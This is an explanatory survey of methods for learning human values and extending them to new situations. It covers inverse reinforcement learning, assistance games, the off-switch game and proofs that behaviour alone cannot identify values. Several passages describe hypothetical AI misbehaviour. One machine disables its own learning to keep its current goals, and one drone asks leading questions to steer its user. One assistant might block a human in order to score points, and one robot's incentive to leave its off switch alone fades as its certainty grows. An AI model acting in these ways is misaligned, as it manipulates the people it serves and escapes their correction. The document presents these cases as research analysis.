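# Methods for learning human values and generalising them to novel situations

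## What it means to learn a value and to generalise it

Value learning is an area of artificial intelligence research that aims to build systems that work out what people care about from evidence and act accordingly. The evidence might be someone's behaviour, a choice between two options, a moral judgement or a page of written principles. It covers only a small fraction of the situations a system will meet, so a method also needs a way to extend the values it learns to situations outside the evidence. Researchers call this value generalisation.

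The main reason to have a machine learn values, rather than have a programmer write them down, is that nobody knows how to write them down well enough. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) imagines a superintelligent machine with the goal of curing cancer without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. If a programmer added a clause against kidnapping, the machine would take the nearest option that the clauses still allowed. Soares compared the problem to recognising cats in video. Writing out by hand what a cat looks like is close to hopeless, but engineers can build a program that learns to recognise cats from labelled examples. Perhaps a program could learn what is valuable in the same indirect way.

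### Values, preferences and the numbers that stand for them

Researchers in this field use the word "value" loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 articles on making AI act in line with human values. It found that definitions of that aim, where given, were "diverse and often shallow". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 papers on the same subject from 2016 to 2024, most of which never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers citing four well-known works on training with human feedback, which explains part of the lean towards preferences but not the missing definitions.

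In value learning, a value is something a person cares about, which guides their choices and their judgement of how things turn out. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) represents a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. This definition allows people to value things they have never thought about. Together, the pairs form a function V that assigns a number to each outcome the person cares about.

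An outcome is a state of the world, which can differ from what a person sees of it. Soares imagines a machine whose owner has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend what it saves on the owner's comfort and report that the friend is safe. An owner who trusts the report may prefer the second outcome, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would.

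The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A utility function represents preferences by giving the preferred option the larger number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if Ann prefers tea to coffee, 2 and 1 serve as well as 200 and 1. Measuring how much she prefers tea takes more evidence, usually her choices among gambles. A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they aren't circular and the person can rank any two options or call them equal. The second condition can fail, since a person may be unable to compare the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda.

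Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error against a numerical score. A reward function is the rule that assigns this score to each situation or action, and researchers use reward functions to represent human values in a form a machine can maximise. Sotala (2016) explains in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that "value" has a separate technical sense in reinforcement learning, in which a situation has high value if one can reliably get from it to situations with high reward. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Miriam gets a flu shot. A program that confuses reward with value may record that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, and miss that she wants to avoid the flu.

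A value's grounding is what the value amounts to in a particular domain, and a person's value system is how much weight they give each value relative to the others. Two parents may both value safety when their child wants to cycle to school. The grounding of safety in that domain might be a helmet and a quiet road, while each parent's value system includes how much weight they give safety relative to the child's independence. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "value learning" only for learning groundings and "value inference" for learning the weights, but most researchers use "value learning" for both.

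### A passing choice and a value the person would endorse

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as fundamental. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a record of preferences leaves out the reasons.

A ranking of options based on a person's choices can also leave out what the person wanted. In a psychological test that Sotala describes, a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and knows that she will get the treats from the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five and so get two. If a choice counts as a preference by definition, these children prefer fewer treats. A single ranking also does not represent conflicting desires well, such as those of a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it.

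Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that these mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction, with no way to tell them apart. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) separates impulse from intention in a mathematical model of someone using a recommendation feed. The user comes with an intention and decides whether to engage with an item, but an impulsive process then determines how long they stay, and staying longer brings them no extra benefit. In this model, a system that treats time spent as a sign of value is measuring impulse.

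Asking people what they value helps less than one might hope. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the biggest influence on whether they wanted AI help, yet urgency had almost no relation to their choices. Effort, which they ranked slightly lower, predicted the choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6. This comparison assumes that choices show what people really prefer, which seems fair enough for help with writing but would be a mistake for the three-year-olds.

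A more promising test is whether the person would stand by the choice. Philosophers use the term "ideally considered" for the preferences a person would have after calm, careful and fully informed deliberation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to determine what they are. *Compass* (2026), which deals with social media feeds, uses what it calls reflective preferences, which people cannot state on demand and only arrive at by continually thinking about their goals and how they want to spend their time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a formal version, in which the person's preferences at the end of a period are used to judge everything that happened during it. On its own, that test would pass a system that had simply persuaded its user to prefer what it did.

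False beliefs also make it hard to decide which desires a machine should serve. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who smokes only because they think smoking has negligible effects on their health. Should a machine serve what this person wants, or what they would want if they knew the risks? De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open, and a method for inferring values will not settle it.

### The parts of a method

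Any method of value learning relies on evidence, an assumption about how that evidence relates to values, and a rule for extending the result to new cases.

The link is easy to overlook. A machine can learn nothing from a choice unless it assumes something about how people choose. The most common assumption goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write it as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

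Under this formula, the probability that a person makes choice c rises exponentially with its expected utility, and β sets how reliably they pick the better option. Suppose Ann's utility is 2 for tea and 1 for coffee. If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 1, she picks tea about 73% of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99%. Researchers can invert the formula to estimate Ann's utilities from a series of her choices. They have also applied it to direct comparisons, stated goals and ordinary sentences.

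The formula assumes that mistakes are random. A child who points at the fuller tray most of the time is repeating the same mistake, and the formula can fit her behaviour only by assigning higher utility to fewer treats. An error in the assumed link between values and behaviour causes an error in the inferred values, however much evidence the machine collects.

The rule for extending learned values to new situations can take many forms. Spotify uses correlations across its users to predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. A designer could instead choose one simple principle, such as maximising pleasure minus pain, and apply it everywhere. Often nobody chooses a rule. A neural network trained on examples returns an answer for any new input, and those answers are the extension.

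### Two separate problems

Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. De Font-Reaulx uses this example to show underdetermination, which means that the same evidence fits several different sets of values equally well. Extra information can help. If the machine's data already show that Ben hates anchovies, that is evidence that he made a mistake.

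Even if the machine correctly interprets everything Ben does, there are many outcomes he will never do anything about. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom. Nobody has watched him avoid one, since he has never had the chance. Yet we know that he would want to, and we know the same about Emmanuel Macron's cousin. The value generalisation problem is the difficulty of getting a machine to reach such conclusions when the evidence covers only a subset S of the outcomes that V covers. The machine's estimate can agree with V on all of S and be badly wrong everywhere else.

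One could call this more underdetermination, since every such estimate fits the evidence equally well. The reason to keep the problems apart is that they need different repairs. A better account of Ben's beliefs and habits sorts out the can. No account of behaviour towards cans, however good, reaches scorpions without a rule for getting there. (De Font-Reaulx's own proposal is to infer unseen values from the known values they serve.)

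The scorpion example looks less daunting once a machine can learn from text, because people have written plenty about scorpions. But text offers little guidance on new technologies and unprecedented disasters, where a mistake could do the most harm. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly argues that preferences revealed by behaviour give reliable information only about choices people encounter in real life. This limit matters little for a music recommender, but the more outcomes a system can bring about, the more of them it needs to judge correctly.

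Sotala also gives a historical example, which is harder than the scorpion one. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. The invention of aeroplanes raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights over their property. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because it took little away from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. A machine that had recorded only that people preferred unlimited ownership of the space above their land, and not why, could not have made that judgement.

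De Font-Reaulx's definition also assumes that there is a fact about how the person would judge each outcome, and it is unclear that there always is. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people in new contexts form their preferences by reflecting and rarely have them beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection can close in exactly one way, gaps that it could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close. The scorpion example surely belongs to the first kind. A landowner's view of aircraft in 1900 might have depended on who explained the matter, in which case no single prediction would be correct.

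### Judging a method

Researchers can compare methods by sample efficiency, which is how little data a method needs to reach a given accuracy. For example, if one shopping assistant needs five of Ben's past baskets to learn his tastes well enough to predict nine in ten of his purchases, and another needs fifty, the first has better sample efficiency.

Suppose an assistant learns what to buy from Ben's choices at his usual shop, where tuna always comes in blue cans. On holiday, it shops for him at a place where tuna comes in red cans and sardines in blue ones. This shop is out of distribution, which means it differs systematically from the cases used in training. The assistant will still buy tuna if that is what it learned to look for, but if it learned to look for blue cans, it will come back with sardines. Colour was a spurious feature, one that accompanied Ben's choice but wasn't the reason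 for it. Robustness is how well a learned value holds up under changes like this, further training, or pressure, such as a shop pushing whatever it wants to sell.

No test in the home shop would tell the two assistants apart. Soares retells an old parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did extremely well on photographs held back from training, then poorly on new ones. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on one day and those without on another, under different skies, and the program had learned to detect brightness. Training on values could go wrong in the same way. A machine trained on examples of happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones might learn to value human-shaped things that proclaim happiness, because few people would think to include a smiling puppet with a low rating.

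### Predicting a value and acting on it

A machine could predict someone's values without being guided by them, just as a con artist can know exactly what a victim cares about and still act against the victim's interests. Soares illustrates this with evolution. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Likewise, a machine clever enough to work out what its makers intended will not automatically do it, so someone has to build it to do so.

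Engineers often teach a system human values in two steps. They first train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output or action. The reward model shapes behaviour once they train another system to score well on it. Either step can fail while the other succeeds.

A machine that acts while it is still learning raises a further difficulty. Suppose it currently gives a high rating to a world full of puppets that mimic happiness, and can predict that more training data would lower that rating. More data would then lead it to make fewer puppets, which is a worse outcome by its current ratings. Soares observes that such a machine might remove the part of itself that learns to prevent this.

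### An agent that is unsure what to value

Decision theorists had a way of handling uncertain preferences before AI researchers took an interest. Cyert and DeGroot introduced "adaptive utility", a theory of how to choose when preferences are initially uncertain, and Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, developed it after years of neglect. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an AI agent with uncertainty of this kind. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, Dewey's worry was that an agent trained simply to maximise reward may pursue rewards that come apart from what people value. So Dewey gave the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on everything the agent has observed and done. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

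Σₕ P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a possible future history and U is a possible utility function. The agent weights each future by how likely it is given the action, and scores it using the utility functions that would seem probable if that future happened.

The post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone delivering a sandwich either to your workplace or to your home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to your wanting it at work and 40% to your wanting it at home, and that a delivery to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. Flying straight to work has an expected value of 0.6. If asking you first reveals your preference but the delay reduces the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the drone asks without anyone having to program it to be polite.

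The designer still has to supply the rule that turns a history into probabilities over utility functions. Similarly, according to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading notes *Superintelligence 21*, designers must define, at least implicitly, a criterion for what is valuable and get the AI to care about it.

A careless rule for learning from your answers can reward the drone for steering you instead of finding out what you want. Suppose home is far away, so that after the delay a sandwich there is worth only 0.6, while one at work is still worth 0.9. An honest question has an expected value of 0.78. A leading question that always gets the answer "work" is worth 0.9 if the rule takes your answer at face value, so the drone does better by asking the leading question. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agent face this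 problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely.

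## Inferring values from what people do

Dewey's agent needs a rule that turns what it has seen into probabilities over utility functions. Inverse reinforcement learning supplies such a rule when the evidence is somebody's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed in 1998, starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense.

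### From actions back to a reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone making a series of choices. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the inverse problem, the machine must infer the reward function from the other components and a record of what the person did in each state.

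Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the original formulation. They assumed that the person acts optimally. If she takes action a* in state s, then a* must lead to a future at least as good as any other action a would:

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a*) · V(s′) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s′) is the "value" of state s′ in the technical sense, meaning the total discounted reward she can expect from s′ onwards. Each observed choice adds inequalities like this one, and any reward function that satisfies them all is a candidate.

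Suppose Ann can cycle to work through the park in 10 minutes or along the high street in 6. Researchers usually treat the reward as a weighted sum of a few features chosen in advance. Here, each minute of travel lowers Ann's reward by t, and each minute in traffic lowers it by a further q. The park route lowers it by 10t and the high street by 6t + 6q. Ann takes the park route, so q must be at least two-thirds of t. One day a flood stretches the park route to 16 minutes and she takes the high street, so q is at most five-thirds of t.

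The machine can now predict choices it has not observed. If Ann moves to a town where she can take a canal path for 7 minutes or a main road for 5, she will take the path for any weights within that range. A program that had only copied her turns would have no basis for predicting her choice in the new town. Predicting choices in new situations is the main attraction of inverse reinforcement learning for value generalisation. But if the path took 10 minutes, the machine couldn't predict which route Ann would take, because her choice would depend on whether q is bigger than t, which the machine hasn't determined.

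More cycling would narrow the range, but it could never rule out that t and q are both zero, because every route would then be optimal, including Ann's. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Their remedy was to pick, from the reward functions that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives no evidence that the chosen function is right, and there are proofs that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone values.

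This doesn't always matter. If a learner's routes have the same total minutes and traffic as Ann's, it earns the same reward as she does under any weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that gets close to an expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. That is good enough for a machine that will do the same job in the same surroundings, but it won't help with the 10-minute canal path.

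### Allowing for mistakes

Nobody chooses optimally every morning, and under strict inequalities one careless turn can rule out the true reward function. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir replaced the search for a single reward function with a probability distribution over many, which combines prior knowledge with evidence from the person's actions. Boltzmann rationality, also known as the noisily rational choice model, links the two:

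P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect under reward function R if she takes action a now and acts well afterwards. As before, β sets how reliably she picks the better option. Bayes' rule then updates the machine's belief:

P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R) · P(R)

A reward function gains probability if it made the observed action likely.

Suppose the machine has only two hypotheses about Ann: the park is worth either one unit of reward more to her than the high street or one unit less. It starts at 50% for each and sets β to 1. As with her tea and coffee, Ann picks the option she likes better about 73% of the time, so when she takes the park, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 73%. Each further park ride multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. After three rides the odds are 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. A ride down the high street would then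 divide the odds by e, lowering the probability to 88%.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one justification for this formula besides convenience. The formula gives the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent between the actions and can spend only limited effort finding out which are good. One problem is that duplicate actions distort its predictions. If Ann likes both routes equally, the formula gives the park a probability of one half. Adding a second, identical path through the park raises this to two-thirds, although nothing Ann cares about has changed. Researchers can avoid this by counting equivalent actions as one.

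### What a wrong β does

If Ann's real β is 1, she takes the route she likes less on 27% of mornings. Suppose a machine assumes a β of 5 and first observes her on one of those mornings. Under that assumption, each ride multiplies the odds by about 148, so after a single ride the machine assigns more than 99% probability to the wrong hypothesis. A machine that assumes a β of 0.1 would assign it 52% and would keep observing. The overconfident machine would probably correct itself eventually, because Ann takes the route she prefers more often than not, but it may have acted long before then.

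Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations where a robot learned which colours of square a person wanted to cross. They also proved that when a person's choice is a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. When the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains a best fit at any β. They advise guessing a low β when in doubt, although a low guess slows learning and can lead a robot that picks its own questions to pick poor ones.

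Measuring β would be better, but behaviour does not reveal it directly. If Ann's β doubled and the difference in reward between the routes halved, her behaviour would not change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common model amounts to setting β to 1, and that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the researcher already knows the reward.

Ghosal and colleagues tried this by giving seven people a goal, then collecting their choices between pairs of routes and their demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. A fitted β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from the pairwise choices, which people got nearly right anyway. Seven people is a tiny sample, but the result makes sense because β depends on how hard the task is as well as on who is doing it. The method requires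 people to adopt a goal a researcher gives them, which is easy enough in a game but much harder for the things they actually care about.

### People who plan badly

A deeper objection is that people make systematic mistakes, as the three-year-olds did with the treats. Chan, Critch and Dragan studied such mistakes in *Human irrationality* (2021). In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid world heads for a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far ahead for them to consider. A noisily rational person would go that way only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a machine using the standard formula infers that it isn't. Across their tests, using the wrong model of the person harmed the machine's learning far more than the irrationality itself did. When the machine knew what the bias was, some irrational people were even easier to learn from than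 rational ones. This can happen because a perfect planner may act the same way under many different reward functions, whereas a biased planner's actions may differ between them.

Fitting the rationality parameter β helps a little. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it reduced the errors caused by short-sightedness and by fixating on the most intense moments of an experience, but not those caused by misjudging how likely good outcomes are. Modelling the bias itself is a better solution, but it requires knowing which bias the person has.

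### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two problems with having a robot passively observe people, infer their reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function would want coffee for itself. They proposed instead giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the method assumes people act as they would if no robot were there. Someone who knows a robot is learning from them might teach it better by slowing down, explaining the steps and showing it where the spare coffee is.

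Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players who act in the same world and receive the same reward:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here aᴴ is the human's action, aᴿ is the robot's, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Teaching by the human and learning by the robot both raise the reward they share, so neither behaviour has to be programmed in.

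A small example shows the benefit of teaching. A person and a robot make office supplies, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly better. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best move is therefore a poor demonstration by the standards of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that assumed she was making the items she valued most would slightly misread her preferences, but it would serve her better than if she had made two staples.

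Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared demonstrations designed to teach a robot with expert demonstrations in a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. The teaching demonstrations did better on every measure they used. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the teacher was moderately rational. If the robot expects near-perfect behaviour, it predicts the same route for many reward functions, so the teacher can't signal which one is hers.

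A robot that ignores teaching can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build with blocks. Two blocks already stand in a stack. The person wants shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, but the robot thinks shape B, with one block at the side and one on top, is more likely. She puts a block at the side. That is the only sensible move for A and one of two sensible moves for B, so the odds of A double. If the robot began with a 20% belief in A, its belief rises to 33%. It still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one at the side, so she gets B either way.

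The robot can solve this by considering why she chose that move over another. Someone who wanted B could have made that obvious by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning reveals the goal in one step.

### Why an unsure machine defers

The sandwich drone asked a question because the answer was worth more than the delay. The same reasoning can give a machine an incentive to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

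Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its action is worth 1 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.7, because she blocks the action whenever it would be bad. The robot leaves the off switch alone because her decision carries information it lacks, so it needs no special respect for off switches.

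If instead she judges correctly with probability p, waiting is worth p − 0.3, which beats acting at once only if p is above 0.7. When gains and losses are equal in size, the robot defers only to someone more likely to be right than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

That seems right for the toddler, but the same calculation applies to any machine that is certain, even one that is wrong. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reworked the problem with a person whose choices are noisy and a machine that learns her tastes from them, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto. They confirmed that the machine must be uncertain about her utility to have a reason not to disable the off switch. Yet a machine that learns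 well becomes less uncertain, and so has less reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. The theory does not explain how to keep the right amount of uncertainty.

### Solving the games

For years the main practical objection was that nobody could solve a large assistance game. The robot has to account for everything the person might want and how each action will change its own later beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a planning problem for a single agent with hidden information, which is easier than the general two-player case but still very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the difficulty by a further exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. But researchers were still working with fewer than 20 possible goals.

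In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled assistance games to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human player sees the plan of a house, but the assistant does not. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes adds one point, and each mistake subtracts one.

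An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself improved results slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

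AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure borrowed from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then simulates sequences of moves and uses those predictions to score them. Placing a block with a predicted 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of each house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

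The choice of simulated human mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models with them. A model based on noisy rationality finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people, and it predicted their moves poorly. It and a similar reward-maximising model produced the worst assistants. The best came from models that imitate recorded people and add some planning. These models are a good reply to the objection that people plan badly, since they learn the link between goals and behaviour from data instead of assuming it. But they could learn it only because the experimenters had chosen the houses and so knew what everyone was trying to build, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about what a person wants from life.

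Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three helpers, without knowing which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

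These houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as its training houses, so the study provides little evidence about goals of an unfamiliar kind. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. This would encourage the assistant to ask questions, but the training's success would depend on how well the judge identifies what the user wanted.

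Theory has since partly caught up. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats over many rounds, in which the human's preference can change from one round to the next. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are already 10²⁰ joint plans. The paper gives efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint plan would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, and so learns how well it served the human's values, which removes most of the problem this field is trying to solve.

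All of these games involve one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves several people with different preferences and tries to maximise their total reward. Each person has a motive to mislead the robot, for instance by acting as if their preferences were stronger than they are. They have less reason to do so if it requires making choices they dislike, and the paper explores how far this keeps people honest.

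## Why behaviour alone cannot identify values

Laidlaw and colleagues had set the goals themselves, but a machine usually sees only what people do. It can't tell from that whether Ben wanted his can of anchovies or meant to pick up tuna. Watching him for longer wouldn't settle the matter, because a habit can also be a repeated mistake, as it was for the three-year-olds who kept pointing at the fuller tray.

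According to one argument, observing behaviour is never enough to identify a person's values. Behaviour depends on what people want and on how they turn those wants into actions, but a machine observes only the actions. Any set of wants can produce any behaviour, given a suitable way of turning one into the other. If this is true, behaviour alone puts no limit on what a person might want.

The last premise is the surprising one, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved it. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill, confusion and bias. Together these produce a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

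p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the human's policy, π, perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, π is compatible with every reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces π regardless of it.

### Four accounts of one can

Suppose we define a reward function that gives Ben 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. A perfectly rational Ben with this reward function would behave exactly as the real Ben does. So would a perfectly anti-rational Ben, who has the opposite reward function and always picks the worst option, and a Ben who has no preferences and simply acts this way. All three accounts predict every purchase he will ever make, but a machine built to help him would act very differently depending on which account it used.

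| Account of Ben | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|
| He wants anchovies and read the label correctly | Leave him the can |
| He wants tuna and misread the label | Swap the can for tuna |
| He hates anchovies and always does what is worst for him | Take the can away |
| He wants nothing and simply acts this way | Anything, since he doesn't care |

Even a cautious machine can have high regret, meaning a large gap between the best result available and the result it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that, whatever the machine does, some reward function leaves it with at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose giving Ben the can is worth either 1 or −1 to him, and withholding it is worth the opposite. A wrong choice then has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, and no strategy can guarantee less, even after years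 of watching Ben.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". That seems slightly off, because what Ben wants is a fact about Ben. The problem is more like solving one equation with two unknowns.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists also have data that fit many theories, and they choose among them using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits. The theory that Ben is anti-rational seems contrived, so one might expect the same rule to exclude it.

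Choosing the simplest account of Ben's behaviour does not identify his values. The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Ben's behaviour has a million lines. Any planner and reward function that explain Ben must then have at least about a million lines between them, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces his behaviour. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts need only a few lines more. For example, a programmer can write the invented reward function by taking the program for Ben's behaviour and adding an instruction to return 1 whenever an action matches its output. These accounts are therefore about as simple as an account of Ben can be.

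The account we would endorse is probably longer, because it has to separate what Ben wants from his mistakes, and human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Ben would include the size of every such bias in every situation. It would also need a standard for what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. Some change their minds about which choice is rational when a researcher argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the account is longer, but nobody has formally defined a reasonable account.

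Occam's razor fails even if the conjecture is false. If we reverse both halves of the correct account of Ben, so that he wants the opposite and his planner pursues the opposite of whatever he wants, the two reversals cancel out and his behaviour stays the same. Adding two minus signs to a program hardly lengthens it, so simplicity can't distinguish what Ben wants from its exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct account of Ben is a single character, but only by already knowing that account. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either.

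### Ambiguity that remains with a known planner

If we assume that Ben is noisily rational, as most inverse reinforcement learning does, some ambiguity remains, but it is milder. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of evidence unchanged. A machine with unlimited data on a noisily rational person's policy cannot detect two kinds of change, or any combination of them.

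One is called potential shaping, and it moves reward around in time:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a person takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′, γ is the discount factor, and Φ assigns any number to each state. Say Ann can go straight to work or stop at a bakery on the way, and γ is 0.9. Suppose we add 90 to her reward for arriving at the bakery and subtract 100 from her reward for leaving it. Leaving comes one step later, so the penalty is discounted to 90 when she sets out, and the two changes cancel. We therefore cannot tell from her behaviour whether she loves arriving at the bakery and hates leaving, or doesn't care about either.

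The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which someone moves around a slippery grid. A step to the right is equally likely to land them directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function could give 1 for each of these landings. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the mirror image of these numbers for landings on the left, and 0 for landing straight up or down, the person behaves identically under either.

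None of this matters if the person really is noisily rational and the machine will work in the same surroundings with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward function then ranks every policy exactly as the true one does.

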